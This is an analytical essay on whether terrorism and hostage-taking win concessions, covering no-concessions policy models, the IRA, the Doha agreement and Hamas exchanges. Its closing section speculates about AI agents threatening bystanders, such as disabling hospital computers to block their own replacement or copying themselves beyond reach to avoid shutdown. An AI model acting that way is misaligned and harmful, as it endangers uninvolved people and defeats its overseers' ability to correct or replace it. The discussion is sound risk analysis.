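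Governments have other reasons to refuse. Neumann's *Negotiating With Terrorists* summarises the usual view that talks give terrorists legitimacy and undermine people who have sought change peacefully. Jenkins's 2018 review for RAND, *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, adds that ransoms pay for further attacks and that releasing prisoners subverts the courts. *Don't negotiate with terrorists, study says* (Sheffer, 2014) reports that even Thomas, who found that African governments talked more to rebels after attacks, advised governments not to negotiate.

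When guerrillas began kidnapping American diplomats in Latin America in 1969, the American policy was mainly meant to get host governments to take responsibility for recovering them, not to deter kidnappings. In March 1973, the Palestinian group Black September took two American diplomats hostage in Sudan and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Richard Nixon told reporters that the United States would not give in to blackmail, and hours later the group killed both Americans and a Belgian official. Jenkins writes that Nixon's answer to one question then became general policy.

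### When the pledge fails

Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to commit itself in advance to refusing hostage-takers' demands. In the model, as Sandler and Arce explain it, the government first decides how much to spend on security, which affects the chance that an attempt to take hostages fails. The terrorist group then decides whether to try, based on its chances of taking hostages and of getting what it demands.

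Suppose a group has a 60 percent chance of seizing a hostage. It gains 10 if the government pays, loses 2 if the government refuses and loses 5 if the attempt fails. If r is the chance of payment, its expected gain is

0.6 × [10r − 2(1 − r)] − 0.4 × 5 = 7.2r − 3.2.

The group makes the attempt only if r is above about 0.44. A pledge works if the group believes it, but several things can undo it.

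| The group | Expected gain | Does it try? |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the pledge | −3.2 | No |
| Thinks there is a 50 percent chance of payment | +0.4 | Yes |
| Believes the pledge, but values the publicity from a refusal at 4 | +0.4 | Yes |
| The same, but better security cuts the chance of seizing a hostage to 50 percent | −0.5 | No |
| Believes the pledge, values publicity at 4 and martyrdom in a failed attempt at 1 | +2.8 | Yes |

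No pledge can deter the group in the last row, and neither can better security, because it gains whether the attempt succeeds or fails.

The government's preferences can also change once it faces a particular hostage. Suppose paying would do it 6 units of harm, counting both money and lost standing. Refusing would do it 4 units of harm if the hostage were an ordinary traveller, but 9 if the hostages were schoolchildren. It would refuse to pay for the traveller, as promised, but would break its promise to save the schoolchildren. Economists call such a promise time-inconsistent, because the government wants to make it but not to keep it later. In 1974, Israel was prepared to trade prisoners for schoolchildren whom Palestinian gunmen had seized at Maalot. In 1985 and 1986, soon after his no-concessions pledge, Reagan's administration traded arms to Iran for American hostages in Lebanon.

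A government could bind itself by raising the penalty for giving way. Sandler and Arce mention punishments for officials and even a constitutional amendment. If breaking the pledge added 4 to the government's loss, it would refuse even in the children's case. But it would then lose 9 instead of 6 in each kidnapping of this kind, so binding itself would be worthwhile only if that prevented more than a third of them.

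Jenkins similarly suggests that kidnappers might ignore the American policy because they don't know about it, don't believe it or don't care. In the database he used, unknown perpetrators took 118 of the 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016. Most of these kidnappers seem to have been criminals who wanted cash. The United States doesn't stop families and employers from paying, so such kidnappers could still expect a ransom.

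### Do concessions lead to more kidnappings?

*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) provides the strongest statistical support for refusing concessions. It analyses how the rate of kidnappings changed over time for three sets of countries: the United States and Britain, the European Union without Britain, and ten countries known for making concessions, most of them in the EU. Depending on the set, it estimates that concessions to kidnappers led to 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, and 26 to 57 percent more over the whole period from 1978 to 2013.

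Jenkins reports how often kidnappers obtained something in these cases:

| Nationality of the hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| EU, without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries known for concessions | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Even for countries that promised to make no concessions, about one case in ten involved concessions, though other governments may have made some of them. Governments' policies do differ, but by less than their public positions suggest.

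The size of the effect is also uncertain. In *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016), Sandler says that each hostage a government buys back leads to about one more kidnapping, so the government is "trading one for one". If governments conceded in 24 percent of cases and each concession led to one more kidnapping, which could itself end in a concession, the total number of kidnappings would rise by about 31 percent, well below the estimates for 2001 to 2013.

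Jenkins finds little evidence that refusing demands deters kidnappers, but somewhat better evidence that meeting them encourages more kidnappings. In September 1969, Brazil released 15 prisoners to free the American ambassador. It released 40 for the German ambassador the following June and 70 for the Swiss ambassador, whom guerrillas seized that December. In Argentina, the government refused demands but companies paid ransoms, so guerrillas turned to kidnapping executives, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

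However, kidnappings also continued in Uruguay, where the government refused to make concessions. By the mid-1970s, kidnappings had declined in all three countries. Jenkins attributes this mainly to the governments' often brutal suppression of the groups. He also points out that kidnappers took only about eight Americans a year on average, too few to show clearly whether the 1973 policy had any effect.

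*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), by the American think tank New America, covers at least 1,185 Western hostages taken since 2001. It found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. The rates per million people below use rough population figures.

| Country | Hostages, 2001–2016 | Per million people | Reported policy |
|---|---|---|---|
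| United States | 225 | 0.7 | Refuses |
| Italy | 148 | 2.5 | Pays |
| France | 143 | 2.2 | Pays |
| Britain | 137 | 2.2 | Refuses |

Adjusting for population makes the American policy look more effective, but Britain's rate is the same as France's. Population is also a poor measure of exposure, which depends on how many citizens are in places such as Iraq, Syria and the Sahara.

### Why the studies disagree

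New America compared totals for different countries, while Brandt and colleagues estimated how many kidnappings would have happened under another policy, so both could be right. If paying ransoms would have led to 87 percent more kidnappings of Americans, New America's figure would have been about 421 instead of 225, and the United States would head the list in either case.

The two studies also count different cases. New America includes hostages taken by pirates and militants, while Horner reports only 84 American victims since 2001 in the data that Brandt and colleagues used.

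A third study, by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton of the U.S. Military Academy at West Point, supports New America's findings. According to Jenkins, they found that jihadists often seized whoever was available and that kidnappings of French citizens had not noticeably increased, although the press often accused France of paying ransoms. If kidnappers rarely know a hostage's nationality in advance, a government's pledge not to make concessions can't do much to protect its citizens.

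But this would also make the harm from ransoms hard to detect. Suppose half the Westerners in a region are French and half are American, and France always pays ransoms while the United States never does. A kidnapper who can't tell them apart has a 50 percent chance of being paid, which in the earlier example is enough to make the attempt worthwhile. French payments would then endanger Americans as much as the French, and a comparison between the two countries would show no effect.

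The expansion of an al-Qaeda branch in North Africa and the Sahara may also have contributed to the increase in kidnappings that Brandt and colleagues attribute to concessions. They estimate that the kidnapping rate rose by 80 percent for the EU after 2006 and by 72 percent for the ten conceding countries after 2008, and the branch was expanding during those years. Jenkins notes that Europeans were easier to find in the region's former French colonies than Americans or Britons. The expansion could have increased both kidnappings and ransoms, although the ransoms may also have helped pay for it.

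There is better evidence that ransom payments encourage kidnapping in general than that a government protects its own citizens by refusing to pay. We can infer little from either finding about larger concessions, such as a withdrawal. Governments have often discussed these in secret with groups they publicly refused to meet.

### Britain and the IRA

In July 1972, Britain's Northern Ireland secretary, William Whitelaw, secretly met IRA leaders in London. The IRA demanded that British forces leave Northern Ireland by 1975, and the talks failed. Britain still kept a back channel to the group through Brendan Duddy, a businessman from Derry, who passed messages between the IRA and British intelligence officers at intervals over the next two decades. Neumann cites this channel as an example of a democracy that negotiated despite its principles.

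The channel was active again in the early 1990s. It stayed open after the IRA's mortar attack on Downing Street in 1991 and a bombing in Warrington that killed two boys in March 1993. That November, Prime Minister John Major told Parliament that it would turn his stomach to talk to the IRA. A newspaper revealed the channel four weeks later.

In December 1993, the British government declared that it had no selfish strategic or economic interest in Northern Ireland and would accept a united Ireland if majorities in both parts of the island agreed. The IRA announced a ceasefire the following August. Britain then insisted that the group start giving up its weapons before its political party, Sinn Féin, could join formal talks. The IRA ended the ceasefire in February 1996 by bombing London's Docklands, killing two men. Tony Blair's Labour government, elected in 1997, let Sinn Féin join the talks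 without prior disarmament once the IRA had restored its ceasefire.

This is some evidence that the bombs gained the IRA better terms. But Blair had a large majority, while Major had come to depend on a few votes in Parliament, including those of unionists who opposed the IRA. The election could therefore explain much of the change.

The April 1998 agreement provided for a shared government, joint bodies with the Irish Republic, changes to policing and the release of most paramilitary prisoners within two years. Some of these terms helped the IRA's leaders keep their supporters behind the ceasefire. But Northern Ireland would remain in the United Kingdom unless a majority there voted to leave, so the IRA did not achieve its main aim. Britain, Ireland and moderate parties had already agreed on a shared government and a cross-border council in 1973, but the IRA opposed that deal and a strike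 by Protestant workers brought it down.

These gains are hard to credit to attacks on civilians. More than half of the roughly 1,700 people the IRA killed were soldiers, police officers or other members of the security forces. Its largest bombs in London in the early 1990s did enormous property damage but killed few people.

In August 1998, a splinter group that rejected the peace process bombed the town of Omagh and killed 29 people. The model in Bueno de Mesquita's *Conciliation, Counter-Terrorism, and Patterns of Terrorist Violence* (2005) predicts such attacks after a deal with moderates. But few militants remained in Northern Ireland, and violence fell sharply over the following years.

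### The Taliban and the Doha agreement

American officials negotiated with the Taliban in Doha, Qatar, while the two sides were still fighting. In an earlier deal, in 2014, the United States exchanged five Taliban prisoners for an American soldier, Bowe Bergdahl. Jenkins explains that the United States treated this as a wartime prisoner exchange, which its no-concessions policy had never covered, and that it had not designated the Taliban a terrorist group. However, in 2012 it had listed the Haqqani network, the Taliban faction that held Bergdahl, as a terrorist organisation.

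Under the Doha agreement of 29 February 2020, the United States promised to withdraw all its troops within 14 months. It also committed to the release of up to 5,000 Taliban prisoners held by the Afghan government, which was not a party to the agreement. In return, the Taliban promised to stop al-Qaeda and other groups from using Afghanistan to threaten the United States and its allies, and to begin talks with other Afghans.

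The withdrawal met the Taliban's central demand and was a far larger concession than any ransom. But it was a response to nearly two decades of guerrilla war, in which the Taliban had taken control of much of the countryside and killed tens of thousands of Afghan soldiers and police. At least one Taliban bombing that killed civilians seems to have delayed the deal. In September 2019, a car bomb in Kabul killed an American soldier and at least ten civilians. President Donald Trump cited the attack when he cancelled a secret meeting with Taliban leaders at Camp David, and the two sides signed their agreement almost six months later than planned.

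The agreement largely stopped Taliban attacks on Americans. No American died in combat in Afghanistan from then until August 2021, when Islamic State's Afghan branch bombed Kabul airport during the evacuation. The US concession did almost nothing to protect the Afghan government. Attacks on Afghans continued, and the Taliban took Kabul that same month.

### Israel's exchanges with Hamas

Hamas and Israel refuse to recognise each other's legitimacy, but they have repeatedly exchanged captives for prisoners through mediators, mainly Egypt and Qatar.

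| Exchange | Captives returned to Israel | Palestinians released | Other main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2011 | 1 soldier | 1,027 | None |
| November 2023 | 81 Israelis | 240 | A week's truce and more aid |
| January–February 2025 | 33 Israelis, 8 of them dead | More than 1,700 | A six-week ceasefire and a partial withdrawal |
| October 2025 | 20 living Israelis, with the dead to follow | Nearly 2,000 | A ceasefire and a partial withdrawal |

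(Hamas also released foreign hostages, mostly Thai farm workers, in 2023 and 2025.)

The soldier in the first exchange was Gilad Shalit, whom Hamas and two other groups captured in a raid on an army post in 2006. His release is evidence about what a guerrilla attack can gain. The later exchanges followed the attack of 7 October 2023, when Hamas and its allies took 251 hostages, most of them civilians.

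The link between the hostage-taking and the prisoner releases is unusually clear, because the deals specified which captives Israel would get back and how many prisoners it would free. The partial withdrawals are harder to attribute to the hostage-taking, because by then Israel had been at war in Gaza for more than a year and was under American pressure to stop.

Hamas won pauses in the fighting and the release of prisoners, but not a Palestinian state. The Gaza health ministry had counted more than 67,000 Palestinian deaths by October 2025, and Israeli troops still held about half of Gaza after a partial withdrawal that month.

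Opponents of concessions often cite the 2011 exchange because one of the released prisoners, Yahya Sinwar, became the leader of Hamas in Gaza and planned the 2023 attack. On the day of the attack, another Hamas leader, Saleh al-Arouri, said that the group had enough captives to free every Palestinian in Israeli prisons. This suggests that Hamas expected Israel to trade again. But Hamas also had other reasons to attack, so it might have done so even if Israel had refused the 2011 exchange.

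### Concessions that nobody admits

A leader who thinks a concession will save lives but lose votes, as Gottfried's experiments suggest it would, has good reason to hide it. Governments with the strictest public pledges have the most to lose if a concession is exposed, so they probably look more faithful to those pledges in the public record than they are.

Hidden concessions make terrorism look less successful than it is. In 1985, hijackers took an American airliner to Lebanon and demanded that Israel free more than 700 prisoners. Israel released some of them during the negotiations but said this was unrelated to the hijacking, and it released 700 more after the last hostages were freed. The United States could say it had conceded almost nothing. A researcher who accepted both governments' accounts would record the hijacking as a failure, although the hijackers got most of what they wanted.

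The opposite error occurs when a group takes credit for something a government would have done anyway. In May 2025, after direct talks with the United States, Hamas released Edan Alexander, an American-Israeli soldier. A week later, Israel began letting limited aid into Gaza after an eleven-week blockade. Hamas officials said an American envoy had promised them this, while Israel's prime minister said allies had objected to the hunger there. Both accounts could be partly true. Such disputes can remain unresolved even when there are written records. In 1993, the British government published messages from its IRA channel. In one, the IRA supposedly said that the conflict was over and asked for advice on ending it. Martin McGuinness, the republican leader who reportedly sent the message, denied it.

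Banning ransoms can make kidnappings harder to count. Chatham House's *‘We do not negotiate with terrorists’* (2022) reports that families in Colombia and Italy became less likely to report kidnappings after those countries outlawed payment. If there are 100 kidnappings both before and after a ban, but families report 80 before it and only 50 after, the ban will seem to have prevented more than a third of them. Comparisons of hostages held abroad also rely on incomplete data. New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* uses data from a hostage charity, press reports, government documents and academic studies, none of which can reliably reveal a secret payment.

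However, deterrence depends on what kidnappers believe about payments, which can differ from both the public record and the truth. Jenkins notes that some groups have mistaken rescues and escapes for disguised deals. Suppose that, in 100 cases, a government pays openly in 10 and secretly in 15, and groups elsewhere wrongly suspect payment in another 15. The recorded payment rate is 10 percent and the true rate is 25 percent, but if those groups also suspect all the secret payments, they will expect payment 40 percent of the time.

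Records of secret dealings can also take decades to become public, although the arms sales to Iran came out after little more than a year. In 1970, Uruguayan guerrillas kidnapped and killed Dan Mitrione, an American police adviser, after Uruguay refused to release 150 prisoners. Jenkins writes that the US government had urged Uruguay to negotiate and had considered paying a ransom disguised as a reward for information, contrary to the usual account that it backed the refusal. Recent campaigns may look less successful than older ones simply because fewer of the relevant documents are public.

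## What armed organisations and their supporters gain

The Provisional IRA gained a great deal as an organisation, even though it did not achieve its outcome goal and Northern Ireland is still part of the United Kingdom. It began in 1969 as a minority that had broken away from the older IRA. By the mid-1970s it had overtaken the group it left, and in 2001 its party, Sinn Féin, overtook its nonviolent rival among Catholic voters in Northern Ireland.

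### Scoring more than one kind of goal

Krause's 2016 article in Spanish, *Cuando el terrorismo es eficaz*, adds tactical success to his two earlier levels, outcome and organisational goals. Tactical success means hitting the intended target at the intended time and causing the intended harm and fear. He rates the attacks of September 11 as a complete tactical success. He rates them as a moderate organisational success because they put al-Qaeda at the centre of the jihadist movement. The attacks failed to drive the United States from the Middle East.

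Only intended effects count in this scheme. The September 11 attacks also weakened the Tamil Tigers, whose supporters abroad gave less afterwards, but al-Qaeda had not intended this.

Krause also counts social changes that no government has to grant. After a bombing at a Shiite shrine in 2006, sectarian attacks drove people out of Baghdad's mixed districts, and the city became mostly Shiite. The Shiite militias gained from this, but no study of concessions would record it. Expelling people from their homes, however, is closer to taking something by force than to coercing a government.

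Richard English's *Does Terrorism Work?* (2016) examines al-Qaeda, the Provisional IRA, Hamas and ETA. It uses four categories of success: strategic victory, partial strategic victory, tactical success and the inherent rewards of the struggle, such as comradeship. A group wins a partial victory if it achieves part of its central goal or a secondary goal such as revenge, or if it sets the agenda and so denies its opponent victory. Tactical success includes publicity, interim concessions and a stronger organisation. English finds that full strategic victories are rare and lesser successes much more common. Some of these, such as revenge, are almost automatic.

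### Recruits, money and survival

Attacks can strengthen or ruin an organisation. Krause argues that violence helped make the Tamil Tigers the dominant Tamil group, but the Quebec Liberation Front lost support after it murdered a provincial minister in 1970.

*The effectiveness of terrorism* reports a 2014 study by Joseph Young and Laura Dugan, which found that armed groups with more competitors tended to have shorter lives, although the strongest groups were less likely to fail as competition grew. By contrast, Brian Phillips found in 2015 that groups tended to last longer if they had a rival with opposing political aims. Among Palestinians, David Jaeger and colleagues found that violence by Fatah drew support to it from smaller secular factions, and that Hamas's gains came from smaller Islamist ones. An attack can therefore increase a group's support without increasing support for its wider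 movement.

Abrahms doubts that terrorism helps organisations much. He argues that if it attracted supporters, terrorist groups would not have so few members compared with groups that avoid it. But small groups may choose terrorism because they are small, and the same selection effect complicates his evidence on concessions.

Fortna suggests that groups may accept a worse chance of political success because terrorism prolongs their wars and so helps them survive. In *Live to Win Another Day* (2014), Benjamin Acosta asks why many militant organisations survive but few succeed. Krause cites him in arguing that survival can help groups succeed, because those that have secured their own position are better able to pursue political goals.

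Organisational gains help explain why a group attacks civilians when a researcher specifies in advance what the group needs and how to measure it. If a group attacks to win recruits from a rival, for example, its membership should rise relative to the rival's. If any gain counts, the claim cannot be disproved. A group of 1,000 that loses 400 members and recruits 300 has shrunk by a tenth, but someone looking for success could still point to the recruits, the headlines or the group's survival.

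### A group's rank in its movement

Krause, in *The Structure of Success* (2014), argues that a group's rank determines whether it pursues its movement's goals or its own. He calls a group significient if it has at least a third of the strongest group's members, money or seats in shared institutions. A movement with only one significant group is "hegemonic". With no serious rival, that group can expect to run a new state, so it has good reason to pursue statehood. A challenger may prefer no state to one governed by its rival. It can also win recruits with an attack while the government retaliates against the leading group, because the government knows that group better.

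Fatah was the weakest of four significant Palestinian groups in 1965, with a few hundred members. It attacked Israel to distinguish itself from the others and to draw them and the Arab states into a war. The larger groups tried to restrain it and later joined in. The 1967 war was a disaster for the Palestinian movement, but by 1969 Fatah had taken control of the PLO.

Leading groups also fight to keep their rank. They sometimes inform on rivals to the government, as the Haganah did to the Irgun, according to a review of Krause's later book in Strategic Studies Quarterly.

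Krause divides the Palestinian movement's history since 1965 into ten periods. He rates the eight in which the movement was fragmented as failures. He rates 1974, when its main groups were allied, as a limited success because the United Nations recognised the PLO, and 1986 to 1996, when Fatah dominated, as a moderate success because of the Oslo Accords.

These results depend on where the periods begin and end. Schulhofer-Wohl (2015), in *Article Review 30*, points out that a longer period around 1974 would count as fragmented, so the same recognition would seem to come from division. He also questions whether Fatah dominated until 1996. Hamas was growing quickly, and Gulf states had cut off the PLO's money after its leader, Yasser Arafat, sided with Iraq in 1990. Israel may have signed the Oslo Accords partly because it feared Hamas would soon leave it with no Palestinian partner. If so,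 competition between Palestinian groups helped produce the movement's largest gain.

### Comradeship

Abrahms went further in *What Terrorists Really Want* (2008), arguing that people join and stay in these groups mainly for the company of other members. He described behaviour that makes little sense for a group seeking a policy change, such as rejecting good compromises, leaving attacks unclaimed, fighting groups with the same aims and refusing to disband after its grievance has gone. He also cited interviews with Turkish militants, who were ten times more likely to say they had joined because of friends than because of ideology.

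Several critics, including the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Paul Staniland, replied to Abrahms in the journal *International Security* in 2009. One difficulty with his argument is that recruits and leaders may want different things. Another is that destroying a rival with the same aims can be strategic, since it may decide who governs later.

In *Terrorism Works, for its Supporters* (2025), Coe, Schram and Yoo suggest another way to explain why terrorist groups keep fighting when they rarely win. In a 2024 draft, they compare these groups to armies. Soldiers also enlist for pay, status and comradeship, but these motives don't explain why a government goes to war. Coe and colleagues argue that to explain terrorism, we should ask what the people who fund and shelter the group expect to gain.

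### Supporters who want less than the group

In their model, a government, a group and the group's supporters disagree about a policy, which can be any point on a line. In an example with invented numbers, the government wants 0, the supporters want 3 and the group wants 10. Each loses one unit a year for every point between the actual policy and the one it wants. The supporters would therefore rather live under the government's policy than the group's.

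Each year, the government sets the policy. The group's supporters then decide how much help to give it, such as money, shelter, silence or honour, and the group decides whether to attack. An attack hurts all three but gives the group a small chance of seizing power for good. Without help, that chance is too small to make attacking worthwhile.

The supporters can't credibly threaten to back the group until it wins, because they don't want it to win. But they can threaten to back it for one year if the government sets a policy below some expected level, here 3. Call the expected policy x\* and the policy the government actually sets x. The group's preferred policy is g, its chance of seizing power in an attack is P, the harm the attack does the government is c, and the discount factor is δ. The government concedes if

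c + P(g − x\*)/(1 − δ) ≥ (1 − P)(x\* − x).

The left-hand side is the harm from the attack plus the risk of being overthrown, and the right-hand side is what the government gains by refusing for a year. If c is 4, P is 1 percent and δ is 0.9, the government gains 2.97 but loses 4.7 by setting the policy at 0, so it sets the policy at 3.

The supporters must also be willing to carry out their threat. Suppose they lose 2 by helping the group and another 5 from the attack and the government's reprisals. They then regain the concession starting the following year, which is worth about 26 to them after allowing for the risk that the group wins, so they would accept the total loss of 7. The group attacks if its rewards from supporters, its small chance of taking power and the restored concession together outweigh its own losses.

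The group wanted 10 and got 3, so a study of its stated aims would record a failure. Its supporters got everything they wanted.

Supporters may even prefer a more extreme group. If the group wanted 20 instead of 10, the government would fear its victory more, and an attack that did 1.3 units of harm, rather than 2.3, could be enough to make the government concede. But the threat would be empty if reprisals raised the supporters' losses from 5 to 25, because helping the group would no longer be worthwhile.

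In the model, q in the attrition inequality, the chance that conceding stops the attacks, can be high even when nobody trusts the group, because satisfied supporters stop helping it. However, the supporters carry out their threat only because they expect that letting one refusal pass would end the concessions for good. If nobody expects this, the government concedes nothing, so coercion by supporters is possible in the model but not certain.

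### Hamas and the IRA as tests

The theory predicts that an armed group's supporters want less than the group does, and that concessions match what the supporters want. After the concessions, support for violence should fall, followed by violence itself. Coe and colleagues tested these predictions with polls of Palestinians and of Northern Ireland's Catholics.

In October 2003, 76 percent of Palestinians preferred two states or an agreed single state, while 21 percent wanted Palestinian rule over both peoples. Support for violence was lower when Israel was making concessions.

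| | Peace process, 1993–2000 | Second intifada, 2000–January 2005 | Gaza withdrawal, February–December 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported attacks on Israeli civilians | 29% | 53% | 41% |
| Israeli deaths per year | 43 | 190 | 51 |

Many Palestinians also saw violence much as the model assumes. In September 2005, 57 percent said attacks were the most important reason for Israel's withdrawal from Gaza. That year, 60 to 70 percent opposed further attacks from Gaza if the withdrawal was complete.

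The figures on violence are less convincing than the polls. They begin with the Oslo Accords, so they can't show that Israeli deaths fell after those concessions. Deaths may well have risen, since the first intifada killed few Israeli civilians in its early years. Before the withdrawal, Israeli deaths had already fallen by more than half between 2002 and 2004, while Israel was reoccupying West Bank towns and building its barrier. The table ends just before Hamas won the Palestinian election of January 2006. Rocket fire from Gaza increased again that year, although most Palestinians had opposed it.

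In Northern Ireland, a poll published three months before the 1998 agreement asked Catholics which parts of a settlement were essential. The most common choice was a bill of rights, at 78 percent, while British withdrawal ranked ninth of 16, at 46 percent. The agreement provided for everything a majority considered essential but left Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom. Republican groups killed about 60 people a year from the late 1970s to 1993, and fewer than ten a year from 1999.

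But most of this decline began with the IRA's 1994 ceasefire, four years before the agreement. The evidence that support for violence fell is also thin, because it comes from two different questions asked twenty years apart. In 1978, 46 percent of Catholics called IRA members basically patriots and idealists, and in 1998 about 25 percent expressed some sympathy with the reasons for republican violence.

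The theory would be weakened if support for violence regularly rose after supporters got what they wanted, or if groups kept attacking at the same rate after losing their supporters. Coe and colleagues accept that groups sometimes defy their supporters, and that some can pay for attacks through crime or savings. These qualifications are reasonable, but defenders of the theory could use them to explain away almost any failed prediction. For a fair test, researchers would have to establish beforehand how much a group depended on its supporters.

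### Violence at the fringe of a nonviolent movement

A government can also respond to attacks by making concessions to people who reject violence. Belgioioso, Costalli and Gleditsch (2019), in *Better the Devil You Know?*, studied this in mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1946 and 2006. They counted a year as having terrorism if groups that shared the campaign's goals carried out at least three attacks.

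They argue that such attacks make a government fear escalation, which gives it a reason to strengthen the moderates. This works only if the moderates can keep their followers from joining the violent fringe, so the attacks should help campaigns with a central leadership and a clear hierarchy. The table shows the chance of substantial gains in a year for a campaign that would have a 30 percent chance with neither feature, calculated from their coefficients.

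| | No terrorism at the fringe | Terrorism at the fringe |
|---|---|---|
| No central hierarchy | 30% | 33% |
| Central hierarchy | 17% | 79% |

The 79 percent is probably too high. If hierarchy and fringe terrorism are unrelated, only about 29 of the roughly 300 campaign years have both, and a few unusual campaigns could account for the result. Neither riots nor a broader measure of fringe violence had a similar effect. Belgioioso and colleagues think this is because organised attacks are a more credible sign of coming war, but it could also mean that the result is fragile.

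In Thailand in 2006, attackers targeted the prime minister, Thaksin Shinawatra, and the justice ministry during large peaceful protests. Thaksin called new elections and mentioned a danger of violence. In Albania in 1990, the communist government agreed to multi-party elections after crowds attacked police officers and public buildings. Both governments worried about escalation, but the attackers mostly targeted officials and state property. In Sri Lanka, the moderate Tamil leaders were weak, and the Tamil Tigers displaced them.

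Moderates would be unwise to encourage such attacks. Belgioioso and colleagues warn that violence can drive away the large numbers of people nonviolent campaigns depend on, and they found no case in which the main movement had organised or colluded in the attacks.

### The attack of 7 October 2023

Hamas gave several reasons for its attack of 7 October 2023. That morning its military commander, Mohammed Deif, called on Palestinians and Hamas's regional allies to join a war to end the occupation. In January 2024 the group said it had also wanted to break the blockade of Gaza and establish a state with Jerusalem as its capital. Khalil al-Hayya, one of its leaders, told the New York Times that the aim was to "change the entire equation". In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported on minutes that the Israeli army said it had found in Gaza. According to the minutes, Yahya Sinwar wanted to stop Saudi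 Arabia from recognising Israel.

By the end of 2025, Saudi Arabia had not recognised Israel, but Hamas had achieved little else on this list. Israel still occupied much of Gaza and had approved 22 new West Bank settlements in May 2025 alone. Hostage exchanges had freed nearly 4,000 Palestinians, but Israel still held more than 9,000, up from about 5,200 before the attack, according to HaMoked, an Israeli human rights organisation.

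How the attack served Hamas as an organisation depends on the date. The polls are by the Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research.

| | September 2023 | December 2023 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palestinians who supported Hamas | 22% | 43% | 35% |
| Palestinians who thought the attack was the right decision | – | 72% | 53% |
| Palestinians killed in the Gaza war, by the health ministry's count | – | About 22,000 | More than 70,000 |
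| UN members that recognised Palestine | About 140 | About 140 | About 157 |

By December 2023, Hamas had nearly doubled its support, which would count as success if measured by popularity. During 2024, Israel killed Deif, Sinwar and Hamas's political leader, Ismail Haniyeh. In January 2025, Reuters reported an American intelligence estimate that Hamas had recruited 10,000 to 15,000 fighters since the war began and lost a similar number. Its size had therefore changed little, but many of the recruits were young and untrained.

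Hamas had governed all of Gaza since 2007. When the October 2025 ceasefire began, its fighters returned to the streets in the areas Israeli troops had left and publicly shot Palestinians they accused of collaborating with Israel. Hamas had survived, but the ceasefire plan gave it no role in government and required it to disarm. In January 2026, the United States announced that a committee of Palestinian technocrats would take over civil administration.

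Coe and colleagues' model fits this case badly. Support for the attack fell, probably because of what Palestinians had suffered in the war, even though no concession had satisfied them. Hamas also had taxes, tunnels and Iranian money, so Palestinians could not have stopped the group just by withdrawing their support.

Palestinians in Gaza suffered enormous losses. The health ministry's count of the dead doesn't separate fighters from civilians, but it includes many thousands of children. By October 2025, about four-fifths of Gaza's buildings were damaged or destroyed, according to the UN's satellite centre. Nearly everyone had fled home at least once by then.

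The clearest gain for the Palestinian national cause was diplomatic. Britain, France, Canada, Australia and several other countries recognised a Palestinian state in September 2025. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas official, had already called the plans for recognition one of the fruits of 7 October, and Israel's prime minister called recognition a reward for terrorism. Both men had reasons to credit the attack with it. The governments said that Hamas must have no part in the state, and Britain had offered to withhold recognition if Israel agreed to a ceasefire and committed to a two-state peace.

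On Krause's scale, recognition by the United Nations is a limited success. Schulhofer-Wohl objects that recognition counts as progress only if it makes statehood more likely. By the end of 2025, it had given Palestinians no additional territory. The recognitions were also mainly a response to the war in Gaza and its toll on civilians. Israel is responsible for how it fought that war, but if the recognitions count as a result of the attack because it provoked the war, so do the war's more than 70,000 deaths.

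## Whether the record would hold for AI agents threatening bystanders

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages or running code. Some researchers worry that an agent might threaten to harm bystanders to coerce a person, a government or another AI agent. For example, it might threaten to disable a hospital's computers unless the company running the agent cancels a plan to replace it. This differs from terrorism by a non-state group, but in both cases the victims are not the people who make the decision.

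*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sets out a research agenda on such conflicts for the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that tries to prevent suffering on a very large scale. Clifton argues that the losses from failed bargaining could grow enormously as the parties become more capable, and that threats may be especially harmful when they are aimed at agents that represent human values. Even an AI system that is indifferent to people has a reason to make them suffer if somebody will give it something to prevent their suffering.

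*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation between AI systems, gives less extreme examples. An agent might threaten to reveal private information obtained through surveillance, or to hack an AI system that acts on the target's behalf. If AI improves hacking more than it improves defences, such coercion could take fewer resources and become more common and harder to detect.

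Clifton suggests studying hostage-taking, ransomware and extortion rackets, but he is unsure how much they reveal about AI systems dealing with each other. He thinks these cases may be more relevant where people still make the decisions.

### Which causes of failure would remain

Nobody has observed an AI agent running a campaign against bystanders, so whether the human record applies to one can only be inferred. That depends largely on why armed groups fail and whether the target is a person or another AI agent.

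Abrahms thinks people infer destructive aims from attacks on civilians. If he is right, they would probably suspect an AI agent of such aims at least as quickly as a human group, since many already fear that AI could turn against humanity. An AI that was the target of coercion might not infer motives from effects, although models trained on human writing can acquire human biases.

People also doubt that concessions will end the harm, because armed groups split and other groups copy their successes. A single agent can't split into factions, but someone could run many copies of it, and other agents could learn that the target gives in. One agent's promise wouldn't bind the others, so this doubt would remain even if every agent kept its word.

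Anger would still matter if people were deciding whether to concede. Gottfried's respondents opposed a concession even when they learned that the attacks had stopped, and a public with the same attitude would make it harder for officials to give in to an AI agent. But the public would have to know about the threat, and an agent, unlike someone who bombs a market, could threaten a minister or a manager in private. If the target were itself an AI, it might not be angry at all, and would then refuse only if its training or instructions led it to.

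Governments might find it much harder to retaliate against an AI agent than against an armed group. A court can order a company to shut down an agent that it runs openly, but an agent that had copied itself onto other people's computers would be harder to find, and it would have no home or family to lose. But it couldn't gain from provocation as armed groups do, because it has no community to win over when a government overreacts.

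Many governments have held out because giving in would have hurt them more than a terrorist group's attacks could. An AI agent might control systems that millions of people depend on, and so be able to do more harm. It might also demand much less than territory, such as permission to keep running, which a government might grant under a smaller threat.

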